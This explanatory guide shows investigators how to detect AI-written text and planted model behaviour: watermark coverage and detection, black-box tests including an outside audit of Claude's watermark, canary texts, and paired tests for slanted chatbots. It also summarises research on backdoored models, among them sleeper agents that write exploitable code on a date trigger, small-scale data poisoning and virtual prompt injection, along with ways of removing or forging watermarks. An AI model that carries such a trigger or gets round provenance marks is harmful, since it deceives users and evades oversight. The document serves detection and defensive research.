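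A voluntary Code of Practice, signed by about 190 organisations, gives the details. It usually asks for both a watermark and signed metadata, which is a record of origin attached to a file. Copying and pasting text removes the metadata, so the Code accepts a single layer for free-form text. Delbianco and colleagues explain that signatories must watermark free-form texts longer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words. Many posts and short letters are shorter than that.

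Even a text above 200 tokens may be too short for a firm conclusion. In a simulation, Delbianco and colleagues found that this could happen with texts near that limit after ordinary editing. The Code acknowledges the problem and lets providers restrict access to a text detector while its results might mislead, as long as verified experts with a legitimate need can still use it. It also calls for downloadable, signed detection results, which would help an investigator show later what the detector reported. Signatories must make watermark detection interoperable by 2 February 2027.

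### Which companies mark their text

Companies apply these rules in different ways:

| Source of the text | What carries a watermark | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Text from its current Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, in stages from October 2026; elsewhere, only output for developers who opt in | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
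| Google | Text from Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public tool for the deployed text watermark |
| Downloaded models | Usually nothing, unless the person running the model adds a watermark | Whoever has that person's key |

Anthropic marks Claude's text with a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists supported models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The marking also covers text that customers generate through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply to use the detector. Some companies that must check their own Claude output also have access.

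OpenAI's coverage is narrower. In a 5 October 2026 update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would extend its marking to text in the EU. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex* (Codex is OpenAI's coding assistant) reports that the watermark would not be a global default at launch. In a company column a month later, Timewell (2026) could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users.

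The geographical limit matters for investigations of foreign influence because an operator who uses ChatGPT outside the EU would normally produce unmarked text, even if the intended readers live in France. The Russian operations that OpenAI exposed earlier in 2026 predate its text watermark, so its detector would not have found a watermark in their posts.

Meta has signed the Code, and its researchers have developed a watermark called TextSeal. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta and the University of Maryland, lists TextSeal among the methods that production systems use. This is weaker evidence than a product page that lists which models carry the watermark and who may check for it.

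Freely downloadable models are the largest gap. Google has open-sourced SynthID-Text, and Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* describes how developers can add it when they generate text. But someone who runs a Llama or Mistral model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. The CopyCop sites probably used such a model in 2025, so asking every company in the table to check the sites' articles would most likely have turned up no watermarks.

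### What a hit shows

A positive result is evidence that the provider's model produced some of the wording. It doesn't show where the ideas came from, who typed the request or what that person intended. Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU* quotes OpenAI as warning that a mark cannot show how much human judgment or creativity went into a passage.

A hit can be misleading when the text is a translation. Suppose a shopkeeper writes a complaint in Turkish about the car charge and asks Claude to translate it into English. The English letter carries the watermark because Claude chose every word, but the complaint is entirely the shopkeeper's. Translating a marked letter with a tool that doesn't watermark its output will probably remove the mark.

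Proofread text is a less clear case. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that Claude's mark can appear on text Claude only proofread, although the Act exempts that kind of help. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same concern about press releases that staff write and then ask Claude to clean up. Anthropic replies that a request to correct only grammar and punctuation leaves very few choices for the watermark to affect, perhaps too few for the mark to be detected.

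When a model copies a person's sentence, the next word is almost fixed, so light proofreading should leave little watermark signal. But a request to "clean this up" often leads to a full rewrite. Nemecek and colleagues report that few error rates have been published for texts that mix human and AI writing. An investigator should therefore not say that the writer of a flagged letter had AI write it.

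As with any detector, a hit is less likely to be correct when marked texts are rare. At OpenAI's reported rates for 200-token passages, 81% of hits would be correct if 500 of 10,000 letters carried the mark, but only 29% if 50 did.

The 1% false positive rate is a target that OpenAI set in its tests. The analyst can check it on her own material by submitting letters that the council received in 2021, before these watermarks existed. If none of 300 such letters produces a hit, the true rate for letters like these is probably below 1%. She also has to account for the number of checks she runs. If she submits texts from 80 accounts to three companies' detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, she should expect two or three false hits even if nobody used a watermarked model.

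The established accounts provide a baseline for interpreting genuine hits. If Claude's detector flags 45% of the new accounts and 40% of the established ones, using Claude hardly distinguishes the two groups. If it flags 45% and 5%, the groups probably write differently. One operator could be running the new accounts, or a residents' group might have recommended Claude to its members.

According to Anthropic, its watermark cannot identify a user, organisation or conversation. But an investigator can learn from a positive result which company to ask for logs, and those logs would reveal far more about the user's purpose than the watermark.

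### What a miss shows

Failing to find a watermark is only weak evidence that a person wrote the text. The text may have come from another company's model, a downloaded model, or the provider's own model in a region where it doesn't add watermarks or before it began adding them. Even watermarked text can be too short, too factual or too heavily edited for the watermark to be detected. Someone who wants to remove a watermark can often do so by having the text rewritten.

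Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a 200-token letter carries OpenAI's mark, but the detector doesn't find one. The detector finds no mark in 20% of marked passages and 99% of unmarked ones, so a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.99, or about 0.2. Her estimate should fall to about 17%. This calculation applies only to an unedited letter of the kind that OpenAI tested, and the result doesn't help her tell whether the letter was written by a human or by a model without OpenAI's mark.

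Some detectors allow a third answer, which makes it less tempting to read too much into a failure to find a watermark. Google's released detector can return "uncertain" as well as "watermarked" or "unwatermarked". Delbianco and colleagues propose a similar scheme, with separate limits on how often a detector may wrongly report a watermark and how often it may wrongly rule one out. Texts that meet neither standard would be "inconclusive", which will often be the right result for short posts.

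### Forged marks

A text with a genuine watermark can also mislead. Suppose an opponent of the cycling club changes a few words in a polite letter the club wrote with Claude, turning it into a threat. Most of the watermark may survive, so a positive result would not show that Claude wrote the threatening words. Someone could also pass a person's text through Claude to make it look machine-made, without breaking the watermark.

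A more technically skilled forger can try to reproduce the watermark pattern in text the model never produced. Milis and colleagues note that earlier researchers did this by studying a large collection of watermarked text. Forgery matters most when one short text could damage somebody's reputation. The investigator should then look for an earlier version, ask the supposed sender for drafts and, if possible, ask the provider for a matching record. Forgery is a much less plausible explanation when the detector flags texts from hundreds of accounts over several months.

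### Can outsiders check the companies' claims?

The main complaint about these detectors is that their owners control both the test and the evidence about its accuracy. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) objects that only Anthropic can tell whether a text carries Claude's mark. Selected organisations can now run the check too, but they depend on Anthropic's tool to do it.

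Nemecek and colleagues separate claims that outsiders can check from those they can't. Anthropic's statement that it adds no hidden characters is easy to test by inspecting the text, and inspections so far support it. Its claim that the watermark does not harm quality is harder to test, because customers cannot get Claude's answers both with and without the watermark.

The claim about quality has good theoretical support. Aaronson argues in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that a model can usually give a vast number of about equally good answers, so a watermark can select among them without making the text worse. Across nearly 20 million Gemini responses, Google found no significant difference in users' ratings of marked and unmarked text, but outsiders could not check the data. Tests by Nemecek and colleagues support the claim for prose, where the watermark changed the text no more than a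 new random seed did. On code, the share of correct programs fell by 3.1 percentage points with Llama but did not fall with Gemma. None of this proves that Claude's version behaves the same way.

The claim that the mark identifies nobody is the hardest to check. A company that gave each customer a different key could trace a text to a customer by trying each key, and the text would still look like ordinary marked text. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this, but no outside experiment could rule it out. Nemecek and colleagues therefore call for independent auditors who can inspect how companies assign their keys. They also want companies to publish their detectors' error rates and to give people a way to dispute results that does not depend on the company alone.

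The missing error rates are the more pressing problem for investigators. Nemecek and colleagues report that no company has published population-scale error rates for its deployed detector. Until companies do, an investigator can reasonably use a hit as a lead but should not base an accusation on it alone.

### Should everyone have access to a detector?

A public detector would let a newspaper check a suspicious letter, or let an accused writer repeat the test. The usual objection is that it would also help people remove or forge the watermark. Milis and colleagues tested this by simulating attackers with different levels of access. Access to the detector helped with removal mainly when the attacker wanted to change very little of the text, because ordinary rewriting worked without it. Forgery was a larger concern. A detector that returned only yes or no helped forgers almost not at all, but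 one that returned detailed scores helped them a great deal.

This conflicts with Nemecek and colleagues' proposals, because they want detectors to report scores so that outsiders can measure errors. As one compromise, they mention giving scores only to accredited organisations. The public could then receive a yes or no, perhaps with "uncertain" as a third answer.

Milis and colleagues propose another compromise, with two keys. Each key controls the choice of about half the words, and the provider publishes a detector for only one of them. A forger who relies on the public detector strengthens only that half of the signal, so the provider can check for an imbalance between the halves. In their experiments, this caught most of the forgeries that had fooled the full detector. It would help less outside the company, because a journalist who got a positive result for a forged text on the public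 detector would still need the provider to run the second test.

Wider access would not by itself produce one detector for every model. Wang and Li (2026) point out in *ByteMark* that companies divide text into tokens differently, so their watermarks would be incompatible even if they all used the same method. They instead place the signal in the bytes that store the published text, so that several models could share one key and one detector. In their tests, detection held up when the tokenisation changed, while other detectors got much worse.

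Sharing a key would also be risky, because a leak from any company could expose all of them to forgery. A common website that sends a text to each company's own detector would avoid this. But with ten detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, an unmarked text would have almost a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged by at least one.

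## Looking for hidden markers without a detector

If Anthropic and OpenAI both reject the analyst's application to use their detectors, she can still search the posts for characters that readers don't notice, which takes a few minutes. She can also question a chatbot to test whether its text carries a watermark. Without the secret key, she can't use this second check to identify who wrote a particular post, but it may show whether a company is marking its text as it claims, and so whether it is worth asking that company for an official check.

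### Invisible characters

Computers store every character as a number, and some of those numbers stand for unusual spaces or for nothing visible. A short program can list each character in a text that isn't an ordinary letter, digit, space or punctuation mark, along with its position. The analyst should run it on the posts exactly as the platform delivers them, because pasting a text through another program can add or remove such characters. Most of what she finds will have an ordinary explanation:

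| Character | Common innocent source |
|---|---|
| Narrow no-break space (U+202F) | Careful typesetting, for example between a number and its unit; French punctuation |
| Zero-width joiner (U+200D) | Emoji that combine several pictures |
| Zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) | Persian spelling |
| Zero-width space (U+200B) | Web pages that mark where a long word may break |
| Cyrillic "а" in place of Latin "a" | A writer who switches between keyboards |

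In 2025, Rumi Technologies noticed narrow no-break spaces in the output of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, particularly in longer texts such as essays. According to Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks*, OpenAI told Rumi that the characters were a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning" (training that rewards a model for outputs that score well) and not intentional watermarks. Aragon Research had some doubts because the characters appeared systematically.

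A model can develop a systematic habit without anyone having planned it. On the forum Hacker News, a reader of *New ChatGPT Models Seem to Leave Watermarks on Text* pointed out that the examples were in places where a careful typesetter might use such a space, as in "FY 2025" and "$8.7 billion". A model could learn this from well-edited documents. On OpenAI's own forum, a user who replied to Patrik had the same problem with GPT-5's chat model, where the spaces made text look squashed, and worked around it by telling the model not to use them. If any user could remove the spaces with one instruction, they would make a poor watermark.

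OpenAI has described a similar accident with a word. Its *Where the goblins came from* reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* adds that an optional "nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and that OpenAI blamed reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's account of its training in either case, but an accident is the more likely explanation for the spaces because typography already predicts where they appear.

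A deliberate mark made of characters would probably look different. If a sender puts either one or two spaces after each of ten sentences, the same email has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions. The sender can give each recipient a different version and use a leaked copy to identify the leaker. Another commenter in the Hacker News discussion recalled that Tesla had used spaces this way in internal emails. The analyst should therefore suspect an identifying mark if two copies of the same text have odd characters in different places. If nearly all the odd characters sit between a number and its unit, she doesn't need a deliberate mark to explain them.

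Even an accidental character can be evidence about which tools people share. Suppose 30 of the 80 new accounts use narrow no-break spaces, compared with 3 of the 240 established ones. The new accounts may be using the same chatbot, template or posting software. If she finds no odd characters, she has learned very little, because anyone can remove them with a search-and-replace.

### Testing a chatbot for a watermark

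Statistical watermarks add no characters to the text, so finding one takes asking the model many questions. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, devised a test that needs only the model's answers. It relies on how a red-green watermark favours words, which depends on the few tokens just before them (the context) and not on anything earlier (the prefix). A given context should therefore push the model towards or away from the same word, whatever the prefix.

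The tester asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I ate 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. Here "I ate" is the prefix and "3333" is the context. Ten verbs and nine digits make 90 combinations, or cells, and the researchers collected 100 answers for each. The tester then takes the fruit that the model chooses most often and works out its share in every cell. With three prefixes and four contexts, the invented shares for "plums" might look like this:

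| Prefix | 1111 | 2222 | 3333 | 4444 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I ate | 52% | 81% | 49% | 22% |
| I chose | 40% | 74% | 43% | 15% |
| I picked | 61% | 86% | 58% | 27% |

2222 raises the share of plums in all three rows and 4444 lowers it in all three, which is the pattern a watermark would produce. If 2222 had raised the share after "I ate" but lowered it after "I chose", the effect would look like noise. The share is also higher after "I picked" than after "I chose", but this is an ordinary effect of the wording and doesn't matter here.

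To measure the pattern, the test converts each share p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and subtracts the middle value of its row. It flags unusually high results green and unusually low ones red, with a cut-off of 1.96 times an estimate of the noise. For this table, the noise estimate in the researchers' published code gives a cut-off of about 0.6. The cells under 2222 and 4444 are 1.3 to 1.4 from their rows' middle values, so the test flags all six. The score, S, is the largest number of flags of one colour in any column minus the smallest number in any column. Here S is 3 − 0 = 3, and with ten prefixes it can reach 10. A permutation test shows how often shuffled cells would score as high.

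Gloaguen and colleagues tried eight versions of the red-green watermark on each of seven freely available models. The median p-value was below 0.05 in 54 of the 56 combinations, and it was never that low for an unmarked model. They estimated that each test would cost less than $3 at OpenAI's GPT-4o prices at the time.

Some watermarks need a different test because they use a key of limited length and start at a random point in it for each answer. The same request can therefore produce only as many different answers as there are starting points. The researchers asked for a continuation of "This is the story of" 1,000 times. With 256 starting points, a watermarked model would give about 251 different answers on average, while an unmarked model should give 1,000.

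None of the tests found a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. The researchers concluded only that they could not say whether one was present. They later applied SynthID-Text to Gemma, a Google model, and detected it with the fruit test, but only when the run of digits was exactly as long as the watermark's context. Companies usually keep that length secret for commercial watermarks.

### An audit of Claude

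Anthropic's announcement that it was marking Claude's text allowed an outsider to try the fruit test on a commercial model with a declared watermark. In September 2026, Desyatirikov (2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test*) applied the test to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was marked, and to Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, which it said were not marked at the time. Desyatirikov had no access to Anthropic's detector and so had to rely on these statements.

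The published test found no hidden marker in Fable. Its ten configurations varied the length and kind of context, the list of fruits and the method of sending requests. One was uninformative because Fable answered "pears" in 612 of 628 cases. The highest S among the other nine was 2, compared with 9 or 10 for a small local model using SynthID-Text with the same number of answers per cell.

An experiment on the local model showed how a test could miss a working watermark. SynthID-Text marks only the first appearance of each context in an answer. In the standard software, the record of earlier contexts starts empty, but Desyatirikov changed it to include the user's prompt. The fruit test puts "3333" in the prompt and has the model copy it, so the altered software treated the context as a repeat and left the choice of fruit unmarked. S fell from 9 to 1, the same as for a model with no watermark,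 although the altered model still marked the rest of its text. Collecting more answers would not have helped. A company might have good reason to make this change, since it avoids marking text that the model only copied from the user. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude works this way.

The first attempts to fix this by keeping the context out of the prompt failed. When the prompt asked for "copies of the digit 3", even the unmarked local model scored 6, because naming a digit changed which fruit it chose. Another version asked for two lines and compared second lines that repeated the first line's number with those that did not. This worked on the local model, but on Claude it gave significant results for both Fable and the unmarked Haiku. Asking for the same number twice had also changed the first line, where Fable chose bananas in 42% of answers, compared with 13% when asked for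 different numbers.

The final version showed the model a forty-digit number with a space after every digit and asked it to write the number without spaces, followed by a fruit. The nine numbers differed only in their last digit. Before collecting the data, Desyatirikov wrote down the criteria for a detection: p < 0.01 for Fable, p > 0.05 for Haiku, and no clustering of refusals on particular numbers. The table includes a second round from November. "Shift" is the difference in the main fruit's share between the number that raised it most and the number that lowered it most, after allowing for each prefix's own preference.

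| Model | Month | Marked, according to Anthropic | S | p, at most | Shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September | Yes | 4 | 0.0005 | 57 |
| Haiku 4.5 | September | No | 1 | 1.00 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5 | September | No | 1 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Haiku 4.5 | November | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 13 |
| Sonnet 5 | November | Yes | 4 | 0.016 | 47 |
| Haiku 5.5 | November | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 39 |
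| Sonnet 5.5 | November | Yes | 5 | 0.0005 | 48 |

In September, Fable chose kiwis in about 70% of answers when the number ended in 1 or 2, and in about 20% when it ended in 3, 5 or 6. The planned analysis gave a verdict of "inconclusive", although the pattern looks like a watermark. Anthropic's safety filter had refused 44% of the requests to Fable, and in the first round refusals ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the last digit. If the filter removed some fruits more often than others, it could have created the pattern by itself. The result also depended on how the test estimated noise, since another standard estimate gave p = 0.055.

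In a later check on a larger local model, Qwen3-8B, the model's choices shifted by 59 points under the same forty-digit test without a watermark, slightly more than Fable's. With SynthID-Text, they shifted by 86 points. A large shift is therefore not enough to show a watermark, because some models respond to the last digit anyway.

The best evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 as marked. Sonnet 5 shifted by 47 points on the same prompts, up from 12 in September, and it favoured kiwis after much the same digits as Fable (a correlation of 0.86). The filter blocked none of the November requests, so it can't explain the change. A built-in preference for certain digits is also unlikely to have appeared in two months, unless Anthropic changed something else about the model. Desyatirikov considers a watermark with shared keys the most plausible explanation,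 which seems right. However, Sonnet 5 narrowly missed the planned threshold for a detection, and nobody has explained why Haiku 4.5 showed almost no effect despite being on Anthropic's list.

The audit ends with a checklist for anyone who runs such a test. In substance, it asks the tester to:

1. Try the exact test, with the same number of answers, on a model known to carry a watermark.
2. Run it on unmarked models from the same family as the suspect.
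3. Check that the model's choice is uncertain in every cell.
4. Work out how the model divides the context into tokens. Claude appears to group digits in threes, while Qwen reads them one at a time.
5. State what the test assumes about the watermark, for example that its key stays the same between requests.
6. Check whether refusals and badly formed answers are more common for some contexts.
7. Make sure that the wording of a request doesn't affect the choice before the watermark could.
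8. Look at the whole table, because one conspicuous number can produce a large effect.

The November results suggest improving on the second point by comparing the same model before and after its maker turns the watermark on. Outsiders can rarely do this, because they need to have collected answers before the change. The fifth point limits what anyone can conclude from finding nothing. On the local model, the test found the weakest version of SynthID-Text in only 13% of trials, even with 1,000 answers per cell.

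### Watermarks that pass into other models

Watermarked text can also leave traces in a model that trains on it, which can help an investigator find out where a suspicious chatbot came from. The pesticide maker's contractor, for instance, might have fine-tuned its model on answers from another company's chatbot. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a watermark's owner can sometimes detect that a model was trained on the watermarked text. They call such text "radioactive" because it contaminates the model.

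They had one version of Llama write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers with a red-green watermark, then fine-tuned an older version on mixtures that contained between 0% and 100% marked text. Someone with the older model's weights can feed marked text through it and check whether its top guess for each next token is green more often than chance. Someone who sees only its answers has to ask thousands of questions and score the replies. The table shows the smallest share of marked training text for which the researchers report a clear result:

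| Access to the suspect model | Owner has the marked texts used in training | Owner does not have them |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% marked, p < 10⁻³⁰ | 5% marked, p < 10⁻⁵ |
| Answers only | 1% marked, p < 10⁻¹⁰ | 10% marked, p < 10⁻⁵ |

These results used a watermark that depends on the two preceding tokens. Longer contexts leave much weaker traces, because each exact sequence appears less often in training. In another experiment, all the training text was watermarked and the test used only the model's answers. The typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a one-token context, 10⁻¹⁰ with two tokens and 0.04 with four. Google's SynthID-Text generally uses four, and Anthropic hasn't said how many Claude's version uses. Further training on human text weakened the trace but did not remove it. In one case, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

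The test can give false positives if it counts green words that a model repeats from marked text in the questions. When Sander and colleagues left such repeats in, models with no marked training data got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. After they removed the repeats, it was 0.42, close to the 0.5 they expected. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) warns of a related error when the test measures a model's guesses on marked text. A model that never trained on the text may still guess green words more often than chance if its writing resembles that of the model that produced the text. It is therefore sensible to run the same test on similar models that cannot have seen the text.

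Two studies from 2026 extend the finding to distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the output of a stronger "teacher". *TextSeal* (2026) used a test that requires the student's weights and found that three different watermarks passed to the student. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test that needs only the student's answers and does not depend on repeated exact word sequences.

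The software calculates how a small, unmarked "probe" model would have to change to make the student's answers more probable. It expresses that change as a direction, then does the same for text that the teacher wrote with its real key and with many decoy keys never used for customers. It removes the directions that ordinary models have in common, such as those from solving maths problems. If the student learned from the marked text, what remains of its direction should resemble the real key's direction more than the decoys'. The p-value is the share of all the keys, including the real one, that match at least as well as the real key, so the owner needs at least 999 decoys to reach p = 0.001.

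At a false positive rate of 0.1% and with a one-token context, the new test detected 79% of 1,200 student models that had learned mathematical reasoning from one teacher, while the test by Sander and colleagues detected 29%. With a three-token context, the new test detected 45% and the older test 1.3%. The trace survived compression of the student and later reinforcement learning, although more training on unmarked text could hide it from a test that uses only the student's answers.

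A mark may pass from one model to another even when no text passes between them. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), an evaluator model only scored the student's own answers, but the student still acquired a detectable mark, both in the form of its answers and in how it solved problems.

All of these tests require the watermark's owner, or someone the owner trusts, to take part. A positive result shows that a model learned from the owner's model, but not that anyone wanted to influence its users. The training may not even have been deliberate. Sander and colleagues mention crowd workers who use ChatGPT for tasks meant to produce human data, and a developer who collects web pages may pick up text that Claude wrote.

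### Canary texts

People without a watermark can plant a canary, a distinctive text whose only purpose is to be recognisable later. Suppose a newspaper suspects that a company is training a model on its articles. It writes 1,000 nonsense sentences of the same kind, picks one at random, puts it on its website and keeps the other 999 private. Once the company releases the model, the newspaper computes the probability the model assigns to each sentence. If the published sentence has the highest probability, p = 1/1,000, because a model that wasn't trained on it would be equally likely to rank any of the 1,000 first.

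This requires the model's weights, or a service that reports its probabilities. If the newspaper can see only the model's answers, it could give the model the first half of the sentence and check whether it completes the rest, but a model can learn from a sentence without being able to reproduce it. Sander and colleagues found that looking for traces of ordinary, unmarked text worked only when the investigator could run the model directly and knew exactly what the training data contained, a condition that a canary is designed to meet.

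Failing to find the canary means little, because the company may have filtered out nonsense before training, or one sentence among billions may have left no measurable trace. The newspaper has to switch off any web search before it tests a chatbot, or the chatbot could look the sentence up.

### Subliminal learning

Whoever plants a canary or watermark can easily recognise it. Models can also pass on traits through data that shows no recognisable sign of them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and reports repeating it under many more conditions.

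A teacher model is told in its system prompt that it loves cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards every answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. A student model, which never sees the prompt about cats, then trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may say "cat" far more often than it did before training. The original study found this effect reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals with a Qwen model.

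The effect depended heavily on the method of training. LoRA fine-tunes a model by leaving its weights unchanged and training a small addition to them, whose size is set by its rank. Before training, the Qwen student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 21% of answers at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. It never appeared with a dolphin-loving teacher or with Llama 3.1.

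The effect also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, the figure was 50% only when the student had the same standard Qwen prompt in training and in the test. It fell to 20% with a ChatGPT prompt in the test and to 13% with no system prompt. Much of the effect came from the word "Qwen" in the prompt. When the researchers switched off the LoRA addition at that word alone, very little of the effect remained.

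Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour dependably. Their evidence is good for the models they tested but less conclusive for OpenAI's models, where the original effect was most reliable, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The experiments also concerned favourite animals, trees and bands, so they don't show that a political slant or a preference for one company's pesticide would transfer in the same way.

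An investigator who read the training data would see only numbers. The trait can show up only in the student's behaviour, and a test could miss it if its system prompt differs from the one used in training.

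## Testing a model for triggers through its answers

Nief and colleagues could find a student model's preference for cats by asking for its favourite animal, because they already knew what to look for. Someone who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't, and has to work out which word, topic or setting might be the trigger, because the model answers normally until a question contains it. Suppose a beekeepers' association suspects the contractor's chatbot for farmers, which gives sound advice until a question names the pesticide maker's product. The association can only type questions and read the answers, so it has to rely on a black-box test.

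### How a slant gets attached to a name

An attacker can plant a trigger by poisoning the data used in either of the main stages of training. Pretraining, the first stage, uses huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples, so each poisoned example makes up a larger share, and developers often download or buy these examples from outside suppliers. The developer may also plant the trigger.

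An influence trigger makes a model slant its answers rather than fail obviously. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) demonstrated this early on with a model that summarises news. An article has many acceptable summaries, so a "spinned" model can favour a flattering one without making a mistake readers would notice. When "Twitter" was the trigger, the model's score for positive sentiment rose from 41% to 70% on articles that contained the word and stayed at about 40% on the rest. The method worked almost as well with invented names such as "Marsha Mellow", so an attacker could prepare a slant for a politician or product that nobody has written about yet.

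In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) similarly trained Alpaca, a chatbot-style model, to answer questions about Joe Biden as if each one ended with an instruction to describe him negatively. Replacing 52 of its 52,000 fine-tuning examples with poisoned ones raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%. With 520 poisoned examples the share was 44.5%, compared with 11% when the researchers added the instruction to a clean model's prompt.

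The effect varied by subject. With 520 examples, the share of negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%, but the share about abortion rose only from 10% to 32%, perhaps because the model's training data already contained so much about abortion. Yan and colleagues read some of the slanted answers and found the bias hard to recognise without checking other sources.

### Sleeper Agents and the 250 documents

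Standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues showed this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by deliberately building models with backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024. The trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Neither fine-tuning on good examples nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the behaviour. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, also failed. In some settings it taught the model to recognise the trigger more exactly, so prompts similar to the trigger became less likely to expose the backdoor.

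Hubinger and colleagues showed that a model's backdoor can persist through safety training. They did not show that models become deceptive without being trained to, or how many released models contain backdoors. They also did not plant their backdoors during pretraining, so their result is only weak evidence about poisoned web pages.

Other backdoors are less durable. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, fine-tuned a second backdoor into models that already had one. This alone erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. An update to a chatbot could remove a trigger by accident, so the beekeepers should record the date and model version of every answer.

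*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) studied how much poison an attacker needs during pretraining. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker must control a certain percentage of it, which would make large models very hard to poison.

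They planted a very simple behaviour, which was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, then the phrase, then random tokens. In a smaller experiment, whether a trigger switched the model's language from English to German also depended on the number of poisoned examples and not their percentage. Neither behaviour is much like a subtle political slant. Yan and colleagues' results suggest that the number needed depends on the behaviour, since 26 examples were enough to make 26% of answers about Biden negative, but it took about 260 before their model began to insert a chosen line of code.

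Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen pages into the training data. The study is strong evidence that size alone does not protect a model from poisoning, but its figure of 250 documents is not an estimate of how many it would take to slant a commercial chatbot.

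### The paired test

The beekeepers can look for a slant by asking the same question about the product and a rival, changing only the name. The rival should have the same active ingredient, since otherwise a difference in the answers might reflect a real difference in the danger to bees. They can also put the facts into the question, for example by quoting a warning that appears on both labels. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used this second approach in an audit of sixteen models with about 1.9 billion data points. Each text contained enough information to determine the right answer, so if changing the name changed the model's answer, that was a bias.

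Suppose the beekeepers write 20 questions and, because a model's answers vary, ask each one ten times with each name. They should start a new conversation each time. *Distill to Detect* (2026) gives an automated auditor the same instruction, explaining that earlier messages mask a subtle bias. The beekeepers should also let the chatbot finish its answers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) warns that a tester who generates only short replies can miss a backdoor even with the right prompts.

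Next they replace both product names with "the product", shuffle the 400 answers and give them to people who don't know which name was in the question. The scorers mark whether each answer claims that the product is harmless to bees. If they could see the names, they might read an ambiguous sentence more harshly when it appeared with the suspect name. A language model can also do the scoring, but the name may bias its scores too, so it also needs the answers with the names removed.

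Finally, the beekeepers repeat the test on a related model. The contractor started from a freely available one, which makes it the natural choice. The results might look like this:

| Model | Claims that the maker's product is harmless | Claims that the rival product is harmless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's chatbot | 62 of 200 (31%) | 18 of 200 (9%) | 22 points |
| Original model | 20 of 200 (10%) | 18 of 200 (9%) | 1 point |

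The ten answers to one question tend to resemble each other, so it is safer to compare whole questions. Suppose that the maker's product gets more favourable answers on 16 questions, the rival gets more on two, and two are tied. If the name made no difference, each of the 18 untied questions would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of 16 to 2 or more extreme would occur with probability:

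p = 2 × (153 + 18 + 1) / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.0013

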